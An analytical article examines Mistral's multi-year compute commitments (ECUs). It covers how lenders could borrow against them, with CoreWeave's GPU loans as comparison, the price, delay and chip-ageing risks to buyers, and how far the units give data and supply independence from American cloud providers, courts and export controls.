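A customer paying €100 million a year could rent about 10 MW at the price Mensch gave French deputies. Servers and networking for 10 MW cost about €220 million, based on Epoch AI's figures, so the €200 million loan would pay for most of them. The loan would cover less than half the cost of a complete 10 MW data centre, which would be about $500 million at Mensch's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt.

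### What makes a commitment useful to a lender?

A bank would look first at the buyer's credit, because the contract's value depends on the buyer's ability to pay. The anchor group appears creditworthy, but the bank would still want to know which legal entity signed, because a small subsidiary's promise is worth much less than its parent's unless the parent guarantees it.

Take-or-pay terms make Mistral's income predictable because buyers pay whether or not they use the capacity. If they paid only for what they used, the bank would have to forecast how much AI each company would need, which would be close to lending with no contract.

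The bank also needs the right to collect the payments if Mistral defaults. Lawyers call the transfer of that right an assignment, and some contracts forbid it without the customer's consent. Project lenders often ask customers to agree separately to warn the bank before cancelling and give it time to fix the problem.

Even a contract that a buyer can't cancel at will usually lets the buyer end it on some grounds, such as very late delivery or the supplier's bankruptcy. The fewer and narrower these grounds are, the more a bank can rely on the payments.

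Finally, the contract should last at least as long as the loan. If only three years of the contract remained when the site opened, and the bank wanted to be repaid within that time, the loan in the example would fall from €200 million to about €129 million. ECUs could easily have this problem if their five-year terms began at signing.

| What a lender wants | What is known about ECUs |
|---|---|
| Buyers with strong credit | Five large, established institutions; the legal entities and each one's share are undisclosed |
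| Take-or-pay payments | Unconfirmed; no minimum payment is public |
| A right to assign the contract to the bank | Undisclosed |
| Few grounds for cancellation | No early exit, according to Lacroix; rights after late delivery or bankruptcy are undisclosed |
| A term at least as long as the loan | About five years, from an unknown starting date |

The flexibility that Mistral promised ECU buyers could make the contracts harder to borrow against. A bank lending to the company that owns the GPUs in Borlänge needs buyers' payments to reach that company. If a buyer can move its work to Bruyères-le-Châtel, some of its payments might go to a different project with a different lender. Mistral could solve this by assigning a fixed part of each commitment to one site. It could also sign a long contract with its own project company and collect from customers itself, but the bank would then depend on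 Mistral's credit as well as the buyers'.

A lender would probably prefer a customer's commitment to rent GPUs over a commitment to buy a finished service, even if the service earned more. If Mistral failed, another operator could take over a rack of GPUs and keep renting it to the same customer. That operator might struggle to replace a service built around Mistral's software and support, although it could run the open-weight models if their licences allowed it.

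### How wind and solar farms borrow

Developers of wind and solar farms have long borrowed against power-purchase agreements in much the same way. A wind farm might sell its electricity at an agreed price for 15 years and operate for 25. The bank can plan to be repaid in full before the contract ends, and the turbines will probably remain useful for years afterwards.

The longer contract allows a much larger loan. With the same €70 million a year, cover ratio and interest rate as before, a fifteen-year loan would come to about €430 million, more than twice the size of a five-year loan. A wind farm with those earnings could therefore borrow a much larger share of its construction cost than a GPU project could.

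In one respect, lending against a good take-or-pay computing contract is less risky than lending to a wind farm. The customer owes the agreed amount as long as the machines are available, however little it uses them. A wind farm earns less in a calm year, so its lenders have to study wind records. The computing lender still has to worry about breakdowns.

Lenders have begun to apply the model to GPUs. According to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026), capital markets are starting to treat AI infrastructure more like power plants with contracted income.

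### How customers' credit changed CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave, one of Mistral's former suppliers, took out three large GPU loans between March and August 2026. Each was backed by contracts with different customers, so comparing the loans gives a rough idea of what a good contract is worth to a borrower.

CoreWeave's March loan was for up to $8.5 billion. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), the customer was Meta, with contracts worth at least $19 billion. The loan was at most about 45% of the contracts' value. The loan in the invented example is 40%, which is at least in a realistic range.

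CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, shows how the structure works. The borrower is a separate company, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII. Its lenders have security over substantially all of its assets and a pledge of its shares. The parent guarantees the debt only for specified "bad acts". Certain problems with important customer contracts count as a default even if the borrower keeps making its payments.

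Moody's rated the loan A3, well within investment grade, the category for borrowers with a fairly low risk of default. CoreWeave called it the first loan of its kind to get such a rating. The company could borrow about $7.5 billion at first and the rest once the equipment was running steadily.

The customers behind the May loan had weaker credit. CoreWeave (2026) described them as two large companies below investment grade and did not name them. Moody's rated the loan Ba2, also below investment grade. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) for this loan shows that the parent had to guarantee the whole debt and keep a higher minimum cover ratio at the borrower.

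In August, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against contracts that averaged only three years. CoreWeave (2026) announced the loan on 10 August, the day before Mistral announced ECUs, and presented it as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips. However, The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that the banks first offered investors 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate, and CoreWeave ended up paying 5.5.

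| 2026 loan | Amount | Customers | Interest above benchmark | Minimum cover ratio | Parent guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 points | 1.15 | Only for specified "bad acts" |
| May | $3.1 billion | Two companies below investment grade | 4.5 points | 1.35 | Full |
| August | $2.6 billion | AI, finance and technology companies, with shorter contracts | 5.5 points | 1.35 | Yes |

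The benchmark is SOFR, the rate on very short-term secured loans in dollars. On $1 billion of debt, the March and May margins differ by $22.5 million a year. CoreWeave paid the higher rate in May even though it had given a stronger guarantee, which suggests that Meta's credit mattered more to lenders than CoreWeave's own. The comparison is imperfect because lenders' appetite for AI debt may also have changed between March and May.

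On these terms, the invented project with €70 million a year for debt payments could borrow about €257 million instead of €200 million. This assumes a cover ratio of 1.15 and interest of 5.9%, the fixed rate on part of the March loan. The figure is an upper limit, because 1.15 is the minimum CoreWeave must maintain, and lenders normally leave some room above it when they set the size of a loan.

### How have the loans performed?

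CoreWeave's revenue rose to $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. It still lost $626 million and had net interest costs of $640 million, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold-out capacity as revenue more than doubles* (2026). Interest took about a quarter of its revenue. The Energy Mag put its debt at $25.15 billion at the end of March, against $2.24 billion in unrestricted cash.

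A loss at the parent does not mean any of these loans is in trouble. Meta's payments go to the project company, whose lenders have first claim on what remains after running costs. No missed payment on the March loan has been publicly reported. But it is too early to call the loan a success, because CoreWeave can keep drawing money until June 2027. Unless the drawing period ends early, the lenders will not start testing the minimum cover ratio until July 2027.

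Even a strong customer can't start paying for machines that aren't ready. In November 2025, the developer of an important CoreWeave data centre fell behind schedule, and CoreWeave issued a weak revenue forecast, according to SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave’s stock wavers on data center delay and lower revenue forecast* (2025). Mistral also relies on other companies' buildings, so a bank would have to examine its landlords and their grid connections as well as its customers.

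### Why fast-ageing chips are a problem for lenders

A lender that finances GPUs can't count on much income from them after the customer's contract ends. An old GPU can still do the work it did when it was new, but customers will pay less for it once newer chips do that work faster and with less power. By contrast, electricity from an old wind turbine sells for the same price as electricity from a new one.

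Suppose the contract in the invented example lasted three years but the loan still ran for five, roughly as in CoreWeave's August deal. When the contract ended, the project would still owe the bank about €89 million, with two payments of €50 million left. If it could then rent out the chips for only half the original price, it would collect €50 million a year. After €30 million in running costs, it would have only €20 million towards a €50 million payment. The 50% fall in price would cut the cash available to repay the bank by more than 70%, because electricity and rent would cost the same.

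The bank could seize the chips, but they would be worth least when better hardware was pushing rental prices down, because other owners would be trying to sell old chips too. Customers under contract would also have the strongest reason to leave then, since they could rent newer machines elsewhere for less. A ban on early exit is therefore worth more to a GPU lender than it might first appear.

Lenders can reduce the risk by getting their money back quickly. The March loan matures after six years, but CoreWeave's fixed-rate terms list a weighted average life of 3.14 years, so the borrower has to repay much of the debt well before the end. CoreWeave can also draw the money in stages, so it can buy chips closer to when it needs them. Mistral will need to do the same for sites that open in 2028 or later. *The AI Gigafactory*, an essay on the European Union's plans for very large AI data centres,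 points out that chips bought now could be outdated before such sites open.

But chips do not always lose value quickly. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said its older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, Fortune reported. Intrator has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible while GPUs are scarce. The loans run until 2031 or 2032, and lenders can't know whether the shortage will last that long.

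### How much borrowing could ECUs support?

In the invented example, five-year contracts worth €100 million a year support about €200 million of debt. On those terms, Mistral would need customers to commit €1.5 billion a year, or €7.5 billion over five years, to borrow €3 billion for the 2027 stage entirely against contracts. The annual commitment would be well above the $1 billion annual revenue rate Mistral expects for its whole business at the end of 2026.

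Split evenly among the five anchor companies, €1.5 billion a year would be €300 million each. CMA CGM's earlier contract with Mistral is worth €20 million a year. The five companies are unlikely to have committed close to €1.5 billion a year, so their ECUs can probably support only part of the borrowing for 2027.

Microsoft could make a much bigger difference, because it has one of the strongest credit ratings of any company. If the July deal that Dastin reported includes a firm contract, that contract could help Mistral borrow as Meta's helped CoreWeave. On terms like those of CoreWeave's March loan, Mistral would need about €1.2 billion a year in contracts, instead of €1.5 billion, to borrow €3 billion.

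The later stages would need far more contracted income. If Mistral borrowed two thirds of the roughly €18 billion needed for servers and networking after 2027, on the terms of the invented example, it would need contracts worth €6 billion a year. At Mensch's rental price, it would have to find customers for about 600 of the 800 MW before the banks lent. It could contract fewer megawatts in advance if customers paid more for finished AI services, or if lenders accepted some uncontracted income.

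### Has anyone lent against ECUs?

No lender appears to have publicly lent against ECUs by early December 2026. The Next Web called them a demand signal that Mistral "can finance against", which describes only a possible use.

Mistral borrowed in March, five months before it announced ECUs, and Linklaters' description of the deal does not mention customer contracts. The banks may have relied on contracts that remain private, or on Mistral's own need for the machines. Either way, the loan shows that Mistral can borrow for GPUs without ECUs, at least for one site. The funding round that Mistral announced in September was equity, not a loan against ECUs, though investors may have taken ECU orders into account.

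ECUs would most obviously help with the loan that the EIB is considering. Binding orders from large companies would reduce the bank's uncertainty about demand. They would ease its doubts about the equipment's useful life only if the payments lasted long enough to repay the loan before the chips lost most of their value.

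## What do the buyers risk by committing for about five years?

ECU buyers could pay for computing capacity that becomes available late, costs more than the market price, runs on ageing chips or no longer suits their work. They also depend on Mistral staying in business and under its present control. Mistral has announced only one protection, the freedom to switch between products. In return for taking these risks, buyers should get capacity when other companies struggle to rent any.

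### Late or missing capacity

Mistral has named sites for only 77 of the 200 MW it plans by the end of 2027, so delay is a serious risk for buyers. A buyer that pays only once the machines are running would not lose money directly, but it would need other computing in the meantime, and short contracts are expensive. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter's analysis of company filings, reports that CoreWeave charges about $40 million per megawatt-year for short contracts. At that price, replacing the hypothetical 5 MW order described earlier for one year would cost $200 million (about €170 million) instead of €40 million. A buyer could reduce this cost by accepting older chips, if any were available.

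Compensation for each week of delay would help protect buyers against late delivery, as would a long-stop date, a deadline after which the buyer can leave without paying. Mistral has announced neither term, and The Next Web wrote that the buyer accepts the delivery risk.

Buyers would also want a rule for sharing capacity when there is too little. If Mistral opened 120 MW instead of 200 MW, it would have to divide the machines among its own researchers, Microsoft and the ECU buyers, and it has not said who would get priority.

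### What happened to customers of other delayed projects?

When a developer fell behind on a CoreWeave data centre in November 2025, CoreWeave told investors that the affected customer had agreed to a later delivery schedule. CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract, and the customer still had to pay for the delayed computing. This is probably the most likely outcome for an ECU buyer if a site is delayed by a few months.

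OpenAI reportedly paused Stargate UK, a project it had announced with Nvidia and the British company Nscale in September 2025. OpenAI was the intended customer, but it had announced only that it would explore taking up to 8,000 GPUs. It could therefore step back much more easily than a company with a five-year commitment and no early exit.

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, some operators slowed or abandoned projects in early 2026 because a jump in memory prices had led manufacturers to charge much more for AI servers. That left customers with fewer suppliers, and by March they could hardly find recent Nvidia chips for any length of contract. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also sells price data and arranges rentals, but its account fits the prices it recorded.

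This last case is the most worrying for ECU buyers, because the shortage that delays a supplier can also make a replacement expensive. A fixed price protects a buyer only if Mistral delivers. If Mistral owes no compensation for delay, it could postpone an order that had become unprofitable and leave the buyer to pay the market rate elsewhere.

### How GPU rental prices moved

The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, fell through most of 2025 and then rose sharply in early 2026. The figures below, in dollars per GPU-hour, come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract prices are based on a 25% advance payment.

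| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.70–3.00 | 3.60 |
| July 2025 | 1.70–2.00 | 2.25–3.00 | 2.79 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | Sold out | Not available |

The midpoint of the one-year range rose 38%, from $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March. The composite index barely moved over the same period. It gives extra weight to the large cloud companies, and SemiAnalysis notes that publicly posted prices often change only after contract prices do.

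Rental prices stayed volatile for the rest of 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, on the index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Rental rates fell from a high level, however. November's spot price for the newer B200 was still 28% above May's, while the price of 24-month contracts had risen by only 14%, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

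A buyer could reduce its price risk with a review clause that ties the ECU price to a market index. No such clause is known, and its effect would depend heavily on the index chosen. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53.

### What a fixed price costs or saves

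Suppose a buyer fixes a price of €3 per GPU-hour for five years and uses the same number of hours each year. The market price also starts at €3, then either falls by 20% or rises by 10% each year.

| Year | Fixed price | Falling market | Rising market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €3.00 | €3.00 | €3.00 |
| 2 | €3.00 | €2.40 | €3.30 |
| 3 | €3.00 | €1.92 | €3.63 |
| 4 | €3.00 | €1.54 | €3.99 |
| 5 | €3.00 | €1.23 | €4.39 |
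| Total, before rounding | €15.00 | €10.08 | €18.32 |

In the falling market, the buyer pays about 49% more than the market total (€15.00 against €10.08). In the rising market, it pays about 18% less. For 1,000 GPUs running all the time, the fixed price comes to €131 million, which is €43 million more than the market total in the falling market and €29 million less in the rising one.

Prices could realistically fall or rise. The one-year H100 price fell by roughly 26% a year between early 2024 and October 2025, then rose sharply.

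A delay before delivery increases how much the buyer could gain or lose by fixing the price at signing. Suppose the buyer agrees to pay €3 and the capacity opens two years later. If market prices fall by 20% a year, the market price will be €1.92 at opening, and over the next five years the buyer would pay 132% more than the market. If prices rose by 10% a year instead, the buyer would pay 32% less. Buyers would therefore do better to agree on a formula for setting the price at opening, unless they are confident that computing will become more expensive.

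The starting price matters as much as the later trend. Suppliers normally charge less per hour for a longer commitment. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates the five-year price of Nvidia's B300 chip at 54% of its one-month price. These figures are estimates, not offers a customer could accept. But if an ECU buyer got the same discount from €3, it would pay about €1.61 an hour and still come out 20% ahead in the falling market, where the break-even price is €2.02.

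Mensch's rental price of €10,000 a year for half a GPU is about €2.28 an hour for a whole one, though ECU prices may be quite different.

### Does the freedom to switch products help?

Being able to switch products protects a buyer from falling prices only if Mistral's exchange rates follow the market. If Mistral converts H100 hours into other services at the original €3, the buyer still overpays.

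If the buyer instead commits €3 a year and Mistral updates its prices to match the market, the same money buys more each year in the falling market. Over five years the buyer would get 8.2 GPU-hours instead of 5, or 64% more. It would no longer overpay, provided it has work for the extra hours. But in the rising market it would get only 4.2 hours, 17% fewer, and lose the protection of a fixed price.

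A buyer would do best with a fixed maximum price and a right to any lower list price. Mistral would probably charge for that, since it would bear the risk whether prices rose or fell. A list price protects the buyer only if it follows the market. With no early exit, Mistral could keep prices high for committed customers while offering discounts to new ones.

### How long do AI chips remain useful?

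AI chips can earn money for much longer than sceptics expected. In 2025 the short seller Michael Burry argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. But SemiAnalysis found that customers were renewing H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same rate they had agreed two or three years before.

Older chips have kept their rental value too. Ornn found that customers were renting 90% of the listed capacity of the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020, on 1 September 2026, up from 74% six months earlier. The spot price rose 20% over that period, even though suppliers were listing 13% more capacity.

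One reason is that a slower chip can still be the cheapest for some work. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, Ornn calculated a cost of $0.12 per million output tokens on an A100 and $0.15 on the much newer B200. For Llama-2-70B, which uses all its parameters for every token, the cost was $0.28 on the A100 and $0.16 on the B200. Ornn combined speed measurements from different set-ups, so small differences in cost are unreliable. Ornn also sells data to people who trade and finance GPUs.

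This is better news for the owner of a chip than for a customer locked into renting it. The A100 remains competitive on some models because it now rents for much less than a new chip, but a customer still paying the rate for a new chip doesn't benefit from the lower price.

Ornn's estimates imply a steep fall in newer chips' prices. In the fourth and fifth years, a B300 would rent for 43% of today's one-month price and a B200 for 31%. The pessimistic case in the example above, a falling market, is close to the B300 estimate, with prices averaging 46% of the starting price over those two years.

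An ECU buyer could protect itself with a refresh clause, which would give it the right to move to newer chips at an agreed exchange rate. For example, if the buyer could switch after two years to a chip that does twice the work, and Mistral counted each hour on the new chip as 1.5 hours, the buyer would get a third more work for its money in the last three years. If it needed all that work, its extra cost compared with buying at falling market prices would drop from 49% to about 29%.

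Mistral plans to install newer Vera Rubin chips at Borlänge, but whether ECU buyers can move to them, and at what rate, is unknown. Even without a clause allowing this, a buyer whose capacity opens in 2028 will probably start with newer chips than one that takes space at Bruyères-le-Châtel now.

### Needs that change

A company that stops a project, or finds a model that needs fewer GPUs, may have to pay for machines it no longer uses. At €3 an hour, a buyer that uses 60% of its hours pays €5 for each hour it uses. If it could sublet the rest at €1.54, the fourth-year price in the falling market, its net cost would drop to about €3.98 per hour used.

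Companies are already trying to sublet computing capacity. SemiAnalysis heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters in early 2026, when anyone with spare GPUs could find a tenant. By December, brokers were describing AI start-ups that wanted to get rid of rented servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The right to sublet is worth least when a buyer most wants to use it, because several companies tend to have spare capacity at the same time.

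An exit right gives buyers stronger protection. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX rents GPUs to Anthropic and Google under contracts that run to 2029, but that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period. In November 2026, Anthropic handed back chips and SpaceX cut the rent on its Blackwell machines from $15.50 an hour to about $11, according to Parekh's newsletter, *AI* (2026). Anthropic could reduce its costs, while SpaceX had to look for new tenants in a weaker market.

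ECU buyers reportedly have no early exit, and Mistral has not disclosed whether they can sublet, carry unused hours into the next year or reduce their orders. Buyers can adapt to some changes by switching products, but only within Mistral's platform. If a buyer's programmers came to prefer a closed model that Mistral doesn't offer, the buyer would have to pay for it on top of its ECUs.

### What if Mistral fails or changes hands?

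The September funding round and the Microsoft deal make it unlikely that Mistral will fail soon, but they offer less assurance over a five-year commitment. Mistral intends to borrow and build on a scale far beyond its current revenue, and the market could weaken before the largest sites open.

If Mistral failed, a buyer that had prepaid could lose its money. A buyer that pays for capacity as it receives it would mainly lose access, though it might also lose a good price if market prices had risen since it signed.

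The data centres would probably survive in some form. Other companies own the buildings, and a lender that took over the chips would want to keep paying customers. Buyers could ask for a written promise that any new operator or lender will honour their contracts. They could also ask Mistral to keep deposits in a separate account. Neither protection is known to exist for ECUs.

If Mistral itself were sold, a customer that chose it for its independence could end up tied to an American owner or to a competitor. Mensch has said the company is "not for sale", and Techzine's *Strategic partnership set to benefit ASML and Mistral AI* called a stock-market listing the logical next step. His statement does not bind future shareholders. A change-of-control clause would let a customer leave after certain kinds of sale, but Mistral has not announced one. ASML and CMA CGM would share in the proceeds as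 shareholders, but Amadeus has no known stake.

### Why would a company accept these risks?

The strongest argument for committing is that computing can become impossible to rent at short notice. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 older GPUs, and half the suppliers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September.

For a company that runs its bookings or customer service on AI, an interruption can cost more than several years of overpaying for GPUs. The company may reasonably treat the extra cost in the falling market as an insurance premium. The November surplus weakens this argument, but the market also looked well supplied in autumn 2025, a few months before on-demand GPUs ran out.

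ECUs may also give ordinary companies access to a part of the market that mainly serves AI laboratories. According to SemiAnalysis, laboratories dominate contracts of four to five years and often order 50 MW or more. An airline-software company does not need that much, but by joining a group of buyers it might get similar terms for a few megawatts. Mistral has not shown, however, that it passes on the lower price.

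Buyers may also gain some influence over what Mistral builds. But a company that cares about a site's location or chips would need to get those terms into the contract before signing, while Mistral still wants it to join the anchor group.

### What are the alternatives?

Renting by the hour suits occasional work and lets a company leave at any time. An H100 rented this way cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in late 2025, compared with $1.45 to $2.00 on a one-year contract. The larger drawback is that on-demand capacity can run out. In February 2026 it sold out, and customers who had it refused to give it up.

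A cloud commitment of one to three years is a compromise. In the falling market above, a buyer that fixed €3 for three years and then signed for two more at the new market price would pay €12.07 in total, a fifth less than with the five-year deal. In the rising market, it would pay €16.99, about 13% more than with the five-year deal. These totals assume the same starting price for both contract lengths, but suppliers usually charge more for a shorter term. Cape Fear Advisors found that recent three-year contracts cost more than $20 million per megawatt-year, while contracts of five years or longer cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. The contracts also differ in customers and chips, so length explains only part of the gap.

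Owning servers gives a company the most control, and many of Mistral's customers already run its models on their own machines. Mistral borrowed roughly $60,000 per chip for Bruyères. Spread over five years of constant use, that is $1.37 per chip-hour, before electricity, staff, interest and the building. If the chips are used 60% of the time, it is $2.28 per hour of use. A company also needs a site that can power and cool a 136 kW rack, which is beyond the capacity of an ordinary office server room.

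The owner keeps whatever the chips are worth after five years. Microsoft will pay the data-centre company IREN about $48 million per megawatt over its five-year contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is slightly more than the $43 million to $45 million per megawatt that IREN is spending on the building and GPUs. IREN still has to pay for power, staff and interest, but it keeps the site. If today's chips last as well as the A100 has, the years after the contract could be quite profitable for IREN.

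| Option | Protection if prices rise | Ability to leave | Who bears the loss as chips age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rental | None | Immediate | Supplier |
| One- to three-year contract | Until it ends | At the end of the term | Mostly the supplier |
| ECU | Depends on the undisclosed price terms | None for about five years, reportedly | Depends on the right to newer chips |
| Owned servers | Strong for existing machines | By selling or renting them out | Owner |

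A large company could combine these options, committing to ECUs for the work it expects to run every day until the early 2030s, using shorter contracts for projects that may not last, and renting by the hour for peaks. An order sized to the steady work would leave few GPUs idle if demand fell short. The buyer would still risk prices falling, but on a smaller commitment.

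## How much independence from American and Chinese suppliers do the units buy?

ECU buyers gain some independence from American cloud companies, but very little from American chip makers. If Mistral, a French company, delivers, it will process their data in Europe on machines it runs itself. Those machines will use Nvidia chips, so the US government could still restrict the supply. Buyers can avoid depending on Chinese suppliers by choosing Mistral's own models over the Chinese ones it also hosts.

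"Sovereign AI" usually means AI whose data, operation and supply a country or company can control, but people disagree about how much control the phrase requires. A service can be European in one layer and American in the next:

| Layer | What an ECU buyer gains | What dependence remains |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | Processing in Europe | Account data and some suppliers' work may be elsewhere |
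| Operator and law | A French operator under French and EU law | American suppliers and a US subsidiary give US courts some reach |
| Chips | Booked access to scarce GPUs | Nvidia designs them, and the US controls their export |
| Model | Open-weight models that the buyer can keep and move | Someone else has to develop the next version |
| Owners and other tenants | A supplier that no single foreign investor controls | Large foreign investors, and Microsoft as a major tenant |

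### Where does Mistral process the data?

Mistral's Regional Endpoints let customers choose whether Mistral processes their requests in Europe or the United States. An endpoint is the web address to which a customer's software sends requests. Mistral's *Regional inference* lists an EU endpoint, a US endpoint and a global endpoint, which is the default. Mistral doesn't promise where it will process requests sent to the global endpoint, so a customer that needs European processing has to choose the EU endpoint and pay 10% more. For example, a million input tokens for GLM-5.2 would cost $1.54 instead of $1.40.

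The EU endpoint also uses data centres in the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Switzerland is outside EU law, although the European Commission accepts its data protection as adequate.

The choice of region covers the request and the model's answer. Mistral may handle account settings, access keys, billing and usage statistics elsewhere. The text of a confidential contract could therefore stay in Europe while a record of the account that submitted it goes to another region.

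Some features don't work regionally, including Mistral's ready-made agents, batch jobs and file storage, and Mistral's regional guarantee doesn't cover workloads that depend on them. The only tool the model can use regionally is function calling, in which it outputs instructions for the customer's own software to carry out. A company can still build its own agents this way, but that takes more work.

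Mistral also makes an exception for sub-processors, the outside companies that handle data on its behalf. It said in its August announcement that "limited, safeguarded transfers" to them may occur outside the chosen region. VentureBeat gives calls to external tools as an example.

Mistral's standard terms give customers little say over which other companies process their data. Customers authorise these sub-processors in advance under the *Data Processing Addendum* (2026). When Mistral adds one, a customer has ten days to object on reasonable grounds under data protection law. A worry about trade secrets or American foreign policy would probably not qualify. If the two sides can't agree, Mistral may end the contract or the affected service.

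Mistral remains liable if a sub-processor fails to protect the data. A customer that isn't satisfied with Mistral's documents can send in an independent auditor once a year, at its own expense and with 90 days' notice. ECU buyers may have negotiated better terms, since their orders are larger and longer than most.

ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026) points out that the exception could matter to regulated organisations, such as those in health care and defence. An ordinary company can probably accept it, because EU law allows transfers of personal data abroad with suitable safeguards. An organisation that must prevent foreign access to its data needs a stricter contract.

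### Does the service still run on Google's machines?

Some of Mistral's data processing probably depends on American suppliers. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, found that Mistral had added the United States to its list of places where it handled personal data on Google Cloud, which had previously included only Ireland. In the same change, Mistral stopped promising to notify customers of "any changes" to its sub-processors and promised notice only when it added or replaced one. Google was already a listed sub-processor, so adding the US location would not have required notice under the new terms.

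Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, a directory entry last checked in May 2026, lists Google Cloud in Ireland as the main provider of inference. The entry may be out of date, because Mistral had been running live workloads on its own hardware since February and has been adding more. Mistral's documentation describes the endpoints as running on GPU infrastructure "managed by Mistral", which could include rented machines.

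The data centre locations suggest that Mistral still rents some of the hardware it uses. The EU endpoint uses data centres in "EU and EFTA countries", but Mistral's known European sites outside France won't open until 2027. The US endpoint almost certainly runs on another company's hardware, because Mistral has no known data centre in the US.

VentureBeat reported in August that Mistral planned a separate endpoint running entirely on infrastructure it controls. Mistral does not seem to have launched it by early December. Mistral's documentation lists only the global, EU and US endpoints. When the company added Z.ai's newer GLM-5.4 on 2 December, it offered the model through the ordinary EU endpoints.

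ECU buyers should be less exposed to this problem than other customers, because their commitments convert into access to "Mistral-built infrastructure". Buyers that rent GPUs at Borlänge will know which machines they are using, but those that spend their units on Mistral's assistant or hosted models should ask for a written promise that these services also run on Mistral's machines.

### How could the CLOUD Act reach data in Europe?

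The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, applies to communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction. When they receive a valid warrant or similar order, they must hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad. An American company therefore can't avoid the law by moving its customers' data to Ireland. The law doesn't give US authorities open access to European servers, and a provider can challenge an order in court.

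A provider may then face conflicting obligations. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order doesn't by itself entitle a company to hand over personal data. The order generally has to rest on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent.

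A US court could reach Mistral's customers most directly through Google. If Google's machines process their requests, the court could order Google to hand over any customer data it controls. How much of that data Google could read would depend on the encryption and who holds the keys.

Mistral also has a California subsidiary, Mistral AI Inc., which must obey US orders for data under its control. According to Europe Alternatives, EU customers contract with the French parent, which limits how much of their data the subsidiary holds. The parent does business in the United States, so a US court might claim jurisdiction over it too. But an order for data on a French company's servers in France would be much harder to enforce than one against Google.

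Digital Realty, the American landlord at Les Ulis, is a smaller concern. A data-centre landlord normally supplies space, power and cooling and has no access to the data on its tenants' servers.

Europe Alternatives reports that Mistral keeps API requests and answers for 30 days by default, but also offers zero data retention, under which it does not keep eligible content after processing. For a buyer worried about the CLOUD Act, this setting may matter more than the choice of region, because a provider cannot hand over data it has already deleted. Mistral and Microsoft also offer models for "fully disconnected environments", according to their joint press release of July 2026. A company that runs a model on its own machines with no outside connection is better protected than it would be under any cloud contract.

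ECUs may reduce a European company's exposure to American courts, but French authorities can still demand its data from Mistral.

### How could export controls stop the chips?

US export controls affect Mistral because its cloud uses Nvidia chips, which Mistral lists as the GB200, GB300 and B300. The US government claims authority over exports of advanced Nvidia chips even when they are made in Taiwan, and it can require a licence based on the destination, the buyer or the intended use.

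Being in the EU doesn't guarantee access to advanced American chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into groups. It placed few limits on France and Sweden but capped the number of advanced chips that Poland and Greece could import. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. A future administration could issue a similar rule and put France in a more restricted group.

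A new US restriction probably wouldn't stop the chips already running at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Nvidia has denied that its chips contain a remote off switch. But the US could block new racks and spare parts, and perhaps some software support. ECU buyers are especially exposed because, in August 2026, about 96% of the one-gigawatt target still depended on future deliveries.

Mistral has few alternatives to Nvidia. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, is also American, and no European company makes a comparable chip at scale. Huawei makes AI chips, but buying them would make Mistral dependent on a Chinese supplier, and the US government has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules.

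Europe has some leverage through ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. Nvidia's products depend on these machines. However, they contain American technology, which gives Washington influence over their export. European governments, not Mistral or its customers, would also have to decide whether to threaten to withhold them.

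An ECU protects a buyer against a market shortage of chips, because Mistral has promised the buyer a share of whatever chips arrive. It does not protect the buyer if the US stops Mistral from getting chips.

### GLM-5.2: a Chinese model on European machines

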